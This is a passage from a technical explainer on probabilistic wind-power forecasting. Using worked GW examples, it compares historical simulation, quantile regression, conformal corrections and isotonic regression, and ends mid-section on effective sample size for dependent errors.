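The second property comes from tilting the line. Apart from the few points on the line, the days with outcomes below it must have the same average point forecast as the whole sample, or a small tilt would reduce the loss. With the historical simulation offset of +1.4 GW, the two outcomes above the 80% quantile forecast occurred on days with point forecasts of 20 and 30 GW, which average 25 GW, compared with 20 GW for the whole sample. Quantile regression prevents misses from persistently clustering at high point forecasts, at least within the calibration sample. It doesn't ensure the right share of misses at every forecast level, because errors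 in the middle of the range can offset errors at both ends.

Both properties depend only on which side of the line each outcome falls, not on its distance from the line. If wind output on the worst day had been 15 GW instead of 27, the 80% line would not move. The 20% line could move, because it passes through that outcome.

### Reading the coefficients

The width of the interval between a low level and a high level is

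$$(a_{\text{high}} - a_{\text{low}}) + (b_{\text{high}} - b_{\text{low}})\, f$$

If the slopes rise with τ, the interval widens as the forecast grows. On the nine days, the slopes at 20%, 50% and 80% are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, so each extra GW of forecast adds 0.2 GW to the width. If the slopes fall with τ, higher forecasts are more certain. If the slopes are equal, the width is constant, and if they all equal 1, the method gives the same kind of forecast as historical simulation.

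The median line shows how the forecast tends to err. Suppose it is 4 + 0.8*f*. A forecast of 10 GW then has a median outcome of 12 GW and a forecast of 30 GW has a median outcome of 28 GW, so low forecasts tend to be too low and high forecasts too high. The intercept of 4 is the predicted median at a forecast of zero, which may be far outside the sample, and does not mean that forecasts are 4 GW too low.

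Quantile regression corrects both a constant bias and one that grows with the forecast, while historical simulation corrects only the constant one. Suppose a forecaster inflates every forecast by 20%, so that 10, 20 and 30 GW become 12, 24 and 36 GW. The slopes fitted by quantile regression shrink by the same factor, so the 20% to 80% interval for the first group of days is still 9 to 11 GW. Historical simulation mixes the small errors of calm days with the large ones of windy days, so it gives the 12 GW forecast an interval of 6 to 10 GW, although the outcomes were 9, 10 and 11 GW.

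### When the lines cross

A 90% quantile can't be lower than an 80% quantile, but lines fitted separately can break this rule. When a higher quantile is forecast below a lower one, it is called quantile crossing. Two lines with different slopes always meet somewhere, so in practice crossing matters only if they meet within the range of forecasts that people will use. On the nine days, the 20% and 80% lines meet at a forecast of zero, which does no harm.

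Without the 33 GW day, however, the two upper lines become

$$\hat q_{0.8} = 1.5 + 0.95 f, \qquad \hat q_{0.9} = 1.1 f$$

The lines for the 80% and 90% quantiles meet at 10 GW, the lowest forecast in the sample. For a new forecast of 6 GW, the 80% quantile forecast is 7.2 GW, which is higher than the 90% quantile forecast of 6.6 GW.

In *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing*, Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2007) distinguish two causes of crossing. Estimation error can make the lines cross even when the true quantiles are straight and properly ordered, and lines can also cross because the true quantiles are curved and straight lines fit them badly. More data reduces the first problem but not the second, for which they recommend a richer set of predictors, such as transformations of the original ones. Koenker points out that if a linear model predicts a series from its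 own past values and the slope varies with τ, the order of the quantiles must reverse somewhere, so the model is at best a local approximation.

The usual repair is to sort the quantile forecasts for each new case. In the example, 6.6 GW becomes the 80% quantile forecast and 7.2 GW the 90% one. Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that sorting brings the estimated quantile curve closer to the true one or leaves it at the same distance. This result applies to the curve as a whole, so the forecast at a single level can still get worse. If the true quantiles were 7.2 and 7.5 GW, sorting would reduce the sum of squared errors from 0.81 to 0.45, but the 80% quantile forecast, which had been exactly right, would become 0.6 GW too low.

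*Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* proves a similar result for the pinball loss, which sorting never increases when we add it up over all levels. The reason is easiest to see if we write the loss as

$$L_\tau(q, y) = \tau\,(y - q) + \max(q - y,\, 0)$$

The second term doesn't contain τ, so swapping two forecasts leaves its total unchanged. Only the products of τ and *q* change. If the forecast at the lower level τ₁ is *q*₁ and the forecast at the higher level τ₂ is *q*₂, with *q*₁ above *q*₂, the swap reduces the total loss by

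$$(\tau_2 - \tau_1)(q_1 - q_2)$$

In the example, this is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 GW, whatever the outcome. Repeatedly swapping neighbours that are out of order sorts a longer list, and each swap reduces the loss.

The result requires equal weights on the levels. Kim, Mahoney and colleagues (2026) warn in *Online Quantile Omniprediction for Proper Losses* that sorting can increase a weighted loss. If the wind delivers 7 GW in the example, sorting raises the loss at the 80% level from 0.04 to 0.32 GW and lowers it at the 90% level from 0.36 to 0.02 GW. Sorting would therefore leave an operator who uses only the 80% quantile worse off that day.

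Sorting can also interfere with methods that adjust their quantile forecasts after every outcome. *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting* (2025) constructs a repeating sequence of outcomes for which sorting the forecasts makes such a method lose its correct coverage.

Isotonic projection, one of two main alternatives to sorting, finds the closest set of forecasts in the right order. For a crossed pair, this means replacing both forecasts with their average, here 6.9 GW. Chernozhukov and colleagues found that sorting performed significantly better in a numerical example, and they consider sorting better suited to steep curves, which quantile curves typically are.

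The other alternative is to fit all the quantile levels together, under constraints that keep them in order. According to *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression*, the constraints may improve accuracy by limiting how freely the model can fit the data, but they make the computation harder and guarantee the order only at points chosen in advance. With a single point forecast as the predictor, two points are enough, because straight lines that are in order at the lowest and highest forecasts are also in order everywhere between them. The quantiles could still cross for a new forecast outside that range.

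### Three designs in forecasting

Forecasters have used quantile regression in several ways that are easy to confuse. In *A Quantile Regression Approach to Generating Prediction Intervals*, Taylor and Bunn (1999) applied it to exponential smoothing, a family of methods that forecast from weighted averages of past values. These methods have no formal procedure for identifying the process behind the data, so a forecaster could either derive intervals from theory by assuming that the method was optimal, or estimate them from past errors.

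Taylor and Bunn combined the two. They modelled the quantiles of the errors from fitting the model as functions of the lead time, the number of periods ahead. They chose lead time as the predictor because theoretical formulas for the error variance depend on it. They then estimated the quantiles with quantile regression, without assuming that the errors were normal or the forecasting method optimal. The results on simulated and real data were encouraging. The offset changes with the lead time, but at any one lead time it is the same for high and low forecasts.

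Nowotarski and Weron (2015), in *Computing electricity spot price prediction intervals using quantile regression and forecast averaging*, wanted to produce a single interval from several point forecasts of the same electricity price. Averaging point forecasts is straightforward, but Weron (2015), in *Advances in probabilistic forecasting*, points out that an average of quantiles is generally not the quantile of the average. For example, if two independent quantities each follow a standard normal distribution, each has a 10% quantile of −1.28, but the 10% quantile of their average is −0.91.

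Their solution, quantile regression averaging, uses the *m* individual point forecasts as predictors of the outcome:

$$\hat q_\tau = a_\tau + b_{1,\tau} f_1 + \dots + b_{m,\tau} f_m$$

The regression chooses the weights and can give a forecast more weight at one quantile level than at another. Uniejewski (2024), in *Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging*, notes that the method can have problems with more than a few predictors and tends to produce intervals that are too narrow for electricity prices. His version smooths the kink in the pinball loss, which usually makes the intervals significantly wider.

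A later design, the quantile regression machine, averages the point forecasts first and uses the average as the only predictor. Uniejewski traces it to a 2020 paper by Marcjasz and colleagues. With five point forecasts, as in Uniejewski's study, it needs two coefficients per quantile level, while quantile regression averaging needs six. But it gives every point forecast the same weight and does not account for how far apart they are, so forecasts of 18 and 22 GW lead to the same quantiles as two forecasts of 20 GW.

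| Design | Quantity whose quantiles the regression predicts | Predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and Bunn | Error from fitting the model | Lead time |
| Quantile regression averaging | Outcome | Several point forecasts |
| Quantile regression machine | Outcome | Average of the point forecasts |

Uniejewski uses "quantile regression averaging" both for Nowotarski and Weron's specific model and for the wider family. That family also includes a version that fits a separate regression to each point forecast and then averages the resulting probability distributions. With only one point forecast, there is nothing to average, so all of these versions reduce to the single line per quantile used on the nine wind days. Zaborowski and colleagues call this case "quantile regression".

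## What each method assumes about the errors

Historical simulation is essentially quantile regression with every slope fixed at 1. Whether fixing the slope makes the quantile forecasts worse depends on how the errors vary with the point forecast.

### When a slope of 1 is right

Suppose that outcomes follow the model

$$y = a + b f + (c + d f)\,u$$

Here *a* + *bf* is the centre of the outcomes for a given forecast, *c* + *df* is their spread, and *u* is noise whose distribution does not depend on the forecast. The spread must be positive. Write *Q*(τ) for the τ-quantile of *u*. For a given forecast, the outcome is at or below *a* + *bf* + (*c* + *df*)*Q*(τ) exactly when *u* is at or below *Q*(τ), which has probability τ. Collecting the terms in *f* gives the τ-quantile of the outcome:

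$$q_\tau(f) = \big[a + c\,Q(\tau)\big] + \big[b + d\,Q(\tau)\big]\, f$$

This is a straight line with slope *b* + *dQ*(τ). Statisticians call the model a location-scale model, and the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) derives the same result for any number of predictors. The nine wind days fit the model with *a* = *c* = 0, *b* = 1, *d* = 0.1 and noise of −1, 0 or +1. The slopes at the 20%, 50% and 80% levels are therefore 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, as before.

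Historical simulation requires a slope of 1 at every level. Since *Q*(τ) changes with τ, that means *b* = 1 and *d* = 0. The errors are then *a* + *cu*, which has the same distribution at every forecast, so pooling them loses nothing. A change in the forecast moves the whole distribution of outcomes by the same amount, or "in lockstep", as Koenker describes this kind of model. If *d* is not zero, historical simulation can still be right at one level. On the wind days it gets the median right because *Q*(0.5) is zero.

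Quantile regression allows any *b* and *d*, and it also works in some situations that the location-scale model excludes. If high forecasts bring a greater risk of a large shortfall but no greater chance of a surplus, the slopes fall below 1 at low levels and stay at 1 at high levels. In a location-scale model, a non-zero *d* changes the slopes in both tails, and *Extremal quantile regression* notes that such models rule out effects specific to one part of the distribution. Quantile regression estimates each level separately, so it needs only the quantiles of interest to be straight lines. If they are curved, the fitted line is an approximation.

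### Bias, uneven spread and missing information

The next examples assume so much past data that estimation error disappears. Whatever goes wrong is then due to the assumptions.

A forecaster might be unbiased on calm days and too optimistic on windy ones. Suppose half of all days are calm, with a forecast of 10 GW and outcomes evenly distributed between 9 and 11 GW. The other half are windy, with a forecast of 30 GW and outcomes evenly distributed between 24 and 26 GW. Historical simulation pools the calm-day errors, centred on zero, with the windy-day errors, centred on −5 GW. This gives offsets of −5.2 and +0.2 GW for the 20% and 80% quantiles. The interval between them is 5.4 GW wide, although 1.2 GW would be enough for either group alone.

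Historical simulation's intervals contain the intended 60% of outcomes on both calm and windy days, but the misses all fall on one side. On calm days, with a forecast of 10 GW, the interval runs from 4.8 to 10.2 GW and every miss is above it. On windy days, when the forecast is 30 GW, the interval is 24.8 to 30.2 GW and all the misses are below it. An operator relying on the 20% quantile would therefore never be short at a forecast of 10 GW, but would be short 40% of the time at 30 GW.

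The variance of the pooled errors shows how the bias becomes width:

$$\operatorname{Var}(e) = \text{average of } \operatorname{Var}(e \mid f) \;+\; \operatorname{Var}\big(\text{mean error at } f\big)$$

The two terms are 0.33 and 6.25 here, so almost all the variance comes from the bias. If the bias were constant, the second term would be zero. Quantile regression removes the bias in this example. Its lines, 1.9 + 0.75*f* and 3.1 + 0.75*f*, are 1.2 GW apart.

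That success depends on there being only two forecast levels, because a straight line can pass through any two points. Add a third group of equally common days, with a forecast of 20 GW and outcomes between 19 and 21 GW. The true medians now bend, and neither method can follow them:

| Point forecast (GW) | Range of outcomes (GW) | True median (GW) | Median, historical simulation (GW) | Median, quantile regression (GW) |
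|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 to 11 | 10 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| 20 | 19 to 21 | 20 | 19.5 | 18.0 |
| 30 | 24 to 26 | 25 | 29.5 | 25.5 |

Both methods still put half of all outcomes below the median forecast. But at a forecast of 20 GW, every outcome is above the quantile regression median, and at 30 GW, every outcome is below the historical simulation median. Quantile regression is closer on average, with a mean absolute error of 1.08 GW against 1.92 GW. Adding a second predictor that is zero up to 20 GW and equals *f* − 20 above it would let the quantile regression line bend at 20 GW and remove the error.

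The spread of the errors can also rise and then fall as the forecast increases. A wind fleet near zero or full output has less room for error than one in between, so suppose the forecasts are unbiased but the errors range over ±1 GW at a forecast of 10 GW, ±3 GW at 20 GW and ±1 GW at 30 GW. This pattern is symmetric around 20 GW, so tilting the regression line in either direction doesn't improve the fit, and the best slope is 1 at every quantile level. Quantile regression therefore gives the same forecasts as historical simulation. The 60% interval extends 0.77 GW on either side of the forecast and contains 77% of outcomes at 10 and 30 GW, but only 26% at 20 GW.

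A better curve does not help when two situations share the same forecast. Suppose the forecast is 20 GW every day. Half the days are calm, with outcomes spread evenly between 19 and 21 GW, and half are stormy, with outcomes spread evenly between 15 and 25 GW. Both methods give a 60% interval of 19 to 21 GW, which contains all the calm outcomes but only 20% of the stormy ones. Its endpoints are the correct quantiles for someone who knows only the forecast. Someone who also knew the type of day would set the 80% quantile 0.6 GW above the forecast on calm days and 3 GW above it on stormy days, instead of 1 GW above it every day. This would reduce the average pinball loss at that level from 0.60 to 0.48 GW.

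Conditional coverage therefore depends on the information we condition on. *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees* (Allen, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues, 2025) cites a general result that forecasts calibrated with respect to more information also score better.

### Average coverage and coverage on a given day

If the errors are exchangeable, historical simulation needs only a small adjustment to gain the conformal guarantee. With 364 past errors, the forecaster uses the 18th lowest for the 5% quantile and the 347th lowest for the 95% quantile. If there are no ties, a new error has a 329/365 chance, or 90.1%, of lying between them. The interpolated quantiles from Definition 7 are slightly closer together, and their coverage is about 89.5%.

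This guarantee covers only the average over all days. Allen and colleagues show that placing the same set of errors around every fitted value produces distributions that are calibrated only in this unconditional sense. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) give a medical example in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. A doctor's 95% prediction intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right for enough older patients to keep the overall rate at 95%.

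Quantile regression has the more ambitious aim of finding the right quantile at each forecast. If the quantiles were known exactly, the interval between them would have the right coverage at every forecast, but the fitted lines are only estimates. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019) explain in *Conformalized Quantile Regression* that estimated quantiles converge to the true ones for specific models under certain conditions, but that no guarantee holds for a finite sample. They say the consequences can sometimes be disastrous, and cite tests of quantile neural networks in which intervals with a nominal coverage of 95% contained well under 50% of outcomes at some settings. A line with two coefficients has much less room to overfit than a neural network, but it has no guarantee either, because the balance between outcomes above and below it is assured only for the days used to fit it.

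Without further assumptions, no method can give useful intervals and also guarantee coverage at each value of the predictors for every possible distribution. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem, due to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman, that when the predictors vary continuously, any method with this guarantee must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every value. For example, the archive may contain no day with a forecast of exactly 21.37 GW, and we can't use other days to bound the outcome there unless we assume that similar forecasts have similar outcomes. Quantile regression makes an assumption of this kind by fitting a straight line.

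Weaker guarantees, which apply to groups of days, also require wide intervals. Suppose an operator wants 80% coverage in every possible group that makes up at least a tenth of all days. An interval with 98% overall coverage is enough, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would make up at most a fifth of its days. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better than this crude solution if it must work for every distribution and every group. A forecaster can do better when the groups are chosen in advance. For example, running historical simulation separately on low, middling and high forecasts gives each group its own guarantee, but leaves fewer errors to estimate from in each group.

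### Dividing errors by a predicted spread

Historical simulation can also adapt to uneven spread if we rescale the errors first. Let *s*(*f*) be a prediction of the typical size of the error at forecast *f*. The method divides each past error by its predicted spread, takes the τ-quantile of the results, and multiplies it by the predicted spread for the new forecast:

$$\hat q_\tau = f + s(f)\; Q_\tau\!\left(\frac{e_1}{s(f_1)}, \dots, \frac{e_n}{s(f_n)}\right)$$

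If the forecasts are unbiased and *s*(*f*) is proportional to the true spread, the scaled errors have the same distribution at every forecast. On the nine wind days, with a predicted spread of a tenth of the forecast, the scaled errors are −1, 0 and +1, three times each. Their 20% and 80% quantiles are −1 and +1, so the intervals are 9 to 11, 18 to 22 and 27 to 33 GW, the same as from quantile regression. The predicted spread does not have to be a linear function of the forecast, so this approach can also handle errors that are largest at middling forecasts. The predicted spread can also depend on other information, such as a storm warning. Scaling does not remove a bias that changes with the forecast, so the forecaster has to correct that bias first.

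The simplest way to predict the spread is to regress absolute errors on the forecast or on other predictors. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) uses the mean absolute deviation because it exists even for some heavy-tailed distributions that have no standard deviation. If the forecaster estimates the spread on separate data, the scaled errors remain exchangeable and the unconditional guarantee still holds. Romano and colleagues point out that when the true spread is constant, the estimated spread still varies, which tends to make the intervals wider.

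Scaling also fails when the shape of the error distribution changes but the average size of the error does not, as *Regression Trees for Fast and Adaptive Prediction Intervals* (2024) illustrates. Suppose errors are always +1 or −1 GW at low forecasts, while at high forecasts they are zero four times out of five and +5 or −5 GW otherwise. The mean absolute error is 1 GW in both groups, so scaling changes nothing. If the groups are equally common, the 90% quantile of the combined absolute errors is 1 GW. An interval extending 1 GW on either side of the forecast has 90% coverage overall, but 100% at low forecasts and 80% at high ones.

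Recent errors also give information about the spread. Cho and Matteson (2026), in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, study time-series foundation models, large models trained on many series so that they can forecast new ones without retraining. These models output their own quantiles, but on daily bike rentals, their 80% intervals contained fewer than 60% of the actual values in some stretches of 100 consecutive forecasts, because large errors cluster in time.

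Cho and Matteson divide each error by the spread that the model reported. They then forecast the size of the next scaled error with GARCH, a standard model of changing volatility in finance. Writing *z* for the scaled error and *s* for the correction to the reported spread, the basic version is

$$s_t^2 = \omega + \alpha\, z_{t-1}^2 + \beta\, s_{t-1}^2$$

With ω = 0.1, α = 0.2 and β = 0.7, for instance, the correction settles around 1 in normal times. A scaled error of 2 raises it from 1 to 1.26, and an error of 5 to 2.41. Quantile tracking, one of the conformal methods in Cho and Matteson's comparison, widens the interval by a fixed step after any miss, however large. They prove that the GARCH interval is closer to the ideal one immediately after a large enough jump in volatility, if the first error after the jump is also large.

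In one set of results, for the foundation model Chronos at the shortest horizons, the root-mean-square gap between local and nominal coverage was 5.1 percentage points with the GARCH-based method, compared with 7.9 points for Chronos's own intervals and between 9.6 and 10.9 points for four conformal methods. The improvement depends on GARCH describing the errors reasonably well, whereas standard conformal methods need no volatility model.

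### Correcting fitted quantiles with held-out errors

Conformalised quantile regression, which Romano and colleagues introduced, adds a finite-sample guarantee to quantile regression. The forecaster fits the lower and upper lines on one part of the calibration sample and uses the other part to check them. Each held-out day gets a score:

$$E_i = \max\big(\hat q_{\text{low}}(f_i) - y_i,\;\; y_i - \hat q_{\text{high}}(f_i)\big)$$

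The score is the distance by which the outcome missed the interval. If the outcome was inside, the score is minus the distance to the nearest edge. For coverage *c* with *n* held-out days, the forecaster takes the *k*-th smallest score, where *k* is *c*(*n* + 1) rounded up as before, and moves both ends of every interval outwards by that amount. A negative score moves them inwards.

Take the lines 0.9*f* and 1.1*f* from the wind example and check them on nine new invented days:

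| Point forecast (GW) | Fitted interval (GW) | Held-out outcomes (GW) | Scores (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 to 11 | 8.7, 10.2, 11.6 | 0.3, −0.8, 0.6 |
| 20 | 18 to 22 | 17.2, 20.5, 23.1 | 0.8, −1.5, 1.1 |
| 30 | 27 to 33 | 25.5, 30.5, 35.0 | 1.5, −2.5, 2.0 |

The fitted intervals contain three of the nine outcomes, although the target is 60%. The sixth-smallest score is 0.8 GW, so the corrected intervals are 8.2 to 11.8, 17.2 to 22.8 and 26.2 to 33.8 GW. These contain six of the nine outcomes. If the held-out and new days are exchangeable, the probability that a new score is at or below the sixth-smallest is at least 6/10, even if the lines fit poorly.

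The coverage guarantee is still only unconditional, so coverage can vary with the forecast. The correction adds the same 0.8 GW at every forecast level, so the corrected intervals adapt to the forecast only as well as the fitted lines do. As a result, they contain all three outcomes at 10 GW, two at 20 GW and one at 30 GW.

The symmetric correction also doesn't control how the misses divide between the two ends, which matters to someone who needs a single quantile. Romano and colleagues therefore give a version that corrects each end separately. For an upper quantile it is

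$$\hat q_\tau^{\text{new}}(f) = \hat q_\tau(f) + Q_\tau\big(y_1 - \hat q_\tau(f_1), \dots, y_n - \hat q_\tau(f_n)\big)$$

with a small rank adjustment for the guarantee. This is historical simulation applied to the fitted line instead of the point forecast. If the "fitted line" is the point forecast itself, the formula reduces to ordinary historical simulation.

Romano and colleagues tested the method on 11 datasets with a target of 90% coverage:

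| Method, using neural networks | Average interval length | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction, absolute errors | 2.16 | 89.9% |
| Conformal prediction, scaled errors | 1.81 | 90.0% |
| Quantile regression, uncorrected | 1.49 | 88.5% |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 1.40 | 90.1% |

Correcting the two ends of the interval separately increased its average length from 1.40 to 1.58. These results may not apply to a single line fitted to a point forecast. The networks had many predictors, and the random split between training and test data made exchangeability plausible, which is often not the case for forecasts ordered in time. Holding out half of the data is also a greater loss when the archive is short.

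### Assuming only that higher forecasts mean higher outcomes

In *Isotonic Distributional Regression*, Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting (2020) replace the straight line with the assumption that outcomes are stochastically higher when the forecast is higher. This means that the probability of exceeding any given level never falls as the forecast rises, or equivalently that no quantile falls. The distributions can otherwise have any shape and spread.

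The method works through one threshold *z* at a time. Each past day gets a 1 if its outcome was at or below *z* and a 0 otherwise. The method then finds the probabilities closest to these values, by least squares, that never rise with the forecast:

$$\min_{\theta_1 \ge \theta_2 \ge \dots \ge \theta_n} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\theta_i - \mathbf{1}\{y_i \le z\}\big)^2 \qquad \text{with days in order of increasing forecast}$$

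Whenever neighbouring values are in the wrong order, the algorithm replaces them with their average. *Postprocessing of point predictions for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices* (Lipiecki, Uniejewski and Weron, 2024) illustrates this with four days, and a similar example can be made for wind. Suppose the forecasts are 10, 15, 20 and 25 GW and the outcomes are 9, 18, 16 and 27 GW. At a threshold of 16 GW, the values are 1, 0, 1 and 0. The middle two are in the wrong order, so both become ½. No other threshold needs a correction, so forecasts of 15 and 20 GW both give outcomes of 16 and 18 GW a probability of ½ each.

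For a new forecast between two old ones, the method interpolates between their distributions. A forecast of 12 GW gives a 60% chance of 9 GW and a 20% chance each of 16 and 18 GW. Beyond the range of past forecasts, the method reuses the distribution at the nearest end. A forecast of 10 GW gives a 100% chance of 9 GW, which shows how overconfident the method can be with only a few days of data.

Henzi and colleagues prove that, among all solutions that respect the order, the same one minimises the CRPS and the pinball loss at every level on the calibration sample. The method has no settings to choose, and its quantiles cannot cross. The fit depends only on the order of the past forecasts, so it can correct a bias of any shape as long as higher forecasts still mean higher outcomes. It can therefore handle both the bias that appears only at high forecasts and the spread that peaks at middling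 ones. However, it gives calm and stormy days the same quantiles when their point forecasts are the same.

The order is itself an assumption. In the location-scale model, it holds if *b* + *dQ*(τ) is at least zero at every level, so that no quantile falls as the forecast rises. If the noise is normal, *Q*(τ) has no lower limit, so some extreme quantile must fall when the spread grows with the forecast. With *b* = 1 and *d* = 0.1, this happens only where *Q*(τ) is below −10, which is too rare to matter. With *d* = 0.5, it affects every quantile below the 2.3% level. Lower quantiles could also fall for a wind fleet that risks storm shutdowns at high forecasts, and quantile regression could fit that negative slope.

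In *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)*, Walz, Henzi and colleagues (2022) consider such violations minor in most applications. They applied isotonic regression to single-number weather forecasts and compared it with a conformal method that fits a straight line and places nearly the same past errors around every fitted value. For temperatures three days ahead, the average CRPS was 0.736 degrees for isotonic regression and 0.731 degrees for the conformal method. Temperature errors have a nearly constant spread, so there was little to gain from a more flexible method. For rainfall one day ahead at Frankfurt airport, isotonic regression scored 0.732 mm and the conformal method 0.886 mm. Moving the conformal method's impossible negative rainfall values to zero improved its score only to 0.850 mm, so those values explain a small part of the gap.

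*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) uses the same technique to compare weather models that produce single-value forecasts. It fits the distributions to the evaluation data, so the scores measure each model's potential accuracy rather than the accuracy a user would have had at the time.

Isotonic regression is likewise optimal for the days used for fitting. Allen and colleagues extend its calibration to new days with a conformal version, which needs exchangeability but not the assumption about order. This version produces a band guaranteed to contain a calibrated distribution, rather than a single distribution. The band is thicker where the archive has few similar forecasts, so it also shows where the estimated distribution is uncertain. In tests on European temperatures and lengths of stay in Swiss intensive care units, the conformal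 version outperformed existing conformal methods.

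## How many past errors each method needs

Both methods need an archive of past point forecasts and their outcomes. The archived forecasts should have the same lead time as the new one, because errors usually grow with lead time. They should also be the versions users had when they made their decisions, because online archives can change. Lipiecki and colleagues compared German wind and solar forecasts for 2015 to 2017, downloaded from the European transparency platform, with the copies used in an earlier study. The median hourly difference was 372 MWh, about 3% of the typical level, and the largest was 6,388 MWh.

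Outcomes also arrive late, so the German calibration window that Uniejewski and Ziel use to forecast day *d* runs from day *d* − 364 to day *d* − 2. This gives 363 complete pairs for each hour of the day, which the calculations below round to 364.

People without an archive of past forecasts have to create one by running the model on old data, which uses up some of that data. Lipiecki and colleagues trained their price model on up to 1,456 days and then needed 182 days of its forecasts for calibration, so their first quantile forecast required 1,638 days of data, about four and a half years. Zaborowski and colleagues note that in monthly competition data, collecting real forecasts instead of fitted values leaves 72 fewer pairs per series.

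### The standard error of an error quantile

Take *n* independent errors and count the share that falls below the true τ-quantile. This share varies from sample to sample like the share of heads in *n* tosses of a biased coin, with a standard error of √(τ(1 − τ)/*n*). To turn an error in the share into an error in GW, divide by the density *p* of the errors at that quantile, which is the share of errors per GW:

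$$\text{SE}(\hat Q_\tau) \approx \frac{1}{p(Q_\tau)} \sqrt{\frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{n}}$$

With 364 errors and τ = 0.95, the share of errors below the true quantile has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. If the errors are normal with standard deviation σ, their density at that quantile is 0.103/σ, so the offset added to the point forecast has a standard error of about 0.11σ. The same calculation gives 0.07σ at the median and 0.20σ at the 99% level. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of errors, so reducing it to 0.10σ at the 99% level would take almost four years of daily errors.

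The share is more precise at the 99% level, with a standard error of half a percentage point, but that is half of the 1% target. An operator who wants shortfalls on one day in 100 could easily get them on one day in 200 or three in 200. There are also so few past errors per GW in the tail that a small inaccuracy in the share changes the offset a lot.

Heavy tails increase the standard error. For a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, it is 0.51σ at the 99% level, instead of 0.20σ for normal errors. Assuming a shape for the distribution helps if the assumption is right. If the errors are normal, calculating the 99% quantile from their estimated mean and standard deviation gives a standard error of 0.10σ, as good as having four times as much data.

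### The price of estimating a slope

Quantile regression has to estimate a slope from the same errors. Suppose the errors have the same distribution at every forecast, so that historical simulation is correct. The large-sample standard error of the fitted quantile is then

$$\text{SE}\big(\hat q_\tau(f)\big) \approx \text{SE}(\hat Q_\tau)\,\sqrt{1 + z^2}, \qquad z = \frac{f - \bar f}{s_f}$$

where *z* is the forecast's distance from the average forecast in standard deviations. The 1 comes from estimating the height of the line and the *z*² from estimating its tilt. An error in the slope pivots the line around the average forecast, so it does no harm there and the most harm at unusually high or low forecasts.

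| Quantile level | Historical simulation | Quantile regression, *z* = 1 | Quantile regression, *z* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.07σ | 0.09σ | 0.15σ |
| 95% | 0.11σ | 0.16σ | 0.25σ |
| 99% | 0.20σ | 0.28σ | 0.44σ |

Over the calibration sample, *z*² averages 1, so quantile regression has twice the variance of historical simulation on average. When the true slope is 1, using quantile regression loses about as much precision as discarding half the past errors.

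When the true slope differs from 1, historical simulation has a bias. If the slope at level τ is 1 + δ and δ is small, the common offset is wrong by roughly δ*s*<sub>*f*</sub>*z*. The expected squared errors of the two methods are then

$$\underbrace{\text{SE}^2 + \delta^2 s_f^2\, z^2}_{\text{historical simulation}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{\text{SE}^2 + \text{SE}^2\, z^2}_{\text{quantile regression}}$$

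with SE standing for the standard error of the common offset. Quantile regression is better when |δ|*s*<sub>*f*</sub> exceeds SE, that is, when a one-standard-deviation change in the forecast should move the offset by more than the offset's own standard error. Suppose wind forecasts have a standard deviation of 8 GW and errors one of 2 GW. With 364 days, estimating the slope pays at the 95% level if the true slope is below about 0.97 or above 1.03, and at the 99% level if it is below 0.95 or above 1.05. With 91 days these margins double.

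Nine wind days are far too few for a large-sample formula, but it still gives a sensible answer. The 80% line has a slope of 1.1, which amounts to 0.82 GW per standard deviation of the forecast. The standard error of the offset is 0.84 GW if the errors are treated as normal. These two figures are almost equal, which fits with quantile regression losing narrowly when each day was left out in turn.

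If the spread grows with the forecast, the slope is further from 1 at more extreme levels, so historical simulation has a larger bias there. For normal errors, the bias is 41% larger at the 99% level than at the 95% level, but the standard error is 77% larger. The spread must therefore grow faster with the forecast to justify estimating a slope at the 99% level.

### Beyond the largest past error

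On average, only 3.64 of 364 errors lie above the true 99% quantile. Definition 7 puts the estimate between the fourth- and fifth-largest errors, so it depends heavily on the size of the errors on a few bad days. The offset from historical simulation also can't exceed the largest past error. If errors are exchangeable, a new one exceeds the largest of 364 with probability 1/365, or about once a year. The rank rule from conformal prediction needs at least 999 past errors to estimate the 99.9% quantile.

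Uniejewski and Ziel come close to this limit. They forecast 201 quantile levels, mostly half a percentage point apart. The most extreme levels, 1/728 and 727/728, represent the minimum and maximum. Each half-point step covers 1.8 past errors. They don't use 401 levels because each step would then cover less than one error, and at least some neighbouring levels would give the same forecast.

Quantile regression can add an offset larger than any past error. On the nine wind days, the largest error is +3 GW, but for a forecast of 40 GW the 80% line gives an upper quantile of 44 GW, an offset of +4 GW. This is extrapolation, though, and at high levels it depends on very few days. A 99% line fitted to 364 days normally passes through two of them and has two or three above it.

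A related limit shows up in British electricity prices. Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, compare a quantile regression forest, which builds its quantiles from past prices, with a neural network that learns a smooth distribution. The forest can't forecast a price higher than any in its training data, whereas historical simulation can if the point forecast is high enough. Still, the forest's 90% intervals contained 71% of prices above £200 per MWh, against 12% for the network. A memory of past spikes is useful when similar spikes return and a liability when a spike is unprecedented. (Even ideal 90% intervals could contain fewer than 90% of these prices, because the test selects hours by their outcome.)

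### Dependent errors count for less

The standard errors so far assume independence. Real errors tend to cluster, and a run of ten bad days in one storm system carries less information than ten separate bad days. Lee and Scholtes give a large-sample formula that allows for this. It replaces τ(1 − τ) with the long-run variance of a series that is 1 when the error is at or below the quantile and 0 otherwise. If ρ<sub>*j*</sub> is the correlation between two of these values *j* days apart, the effective sample size is

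$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + 2\sum_{j \ge 1} \rho_j}$$

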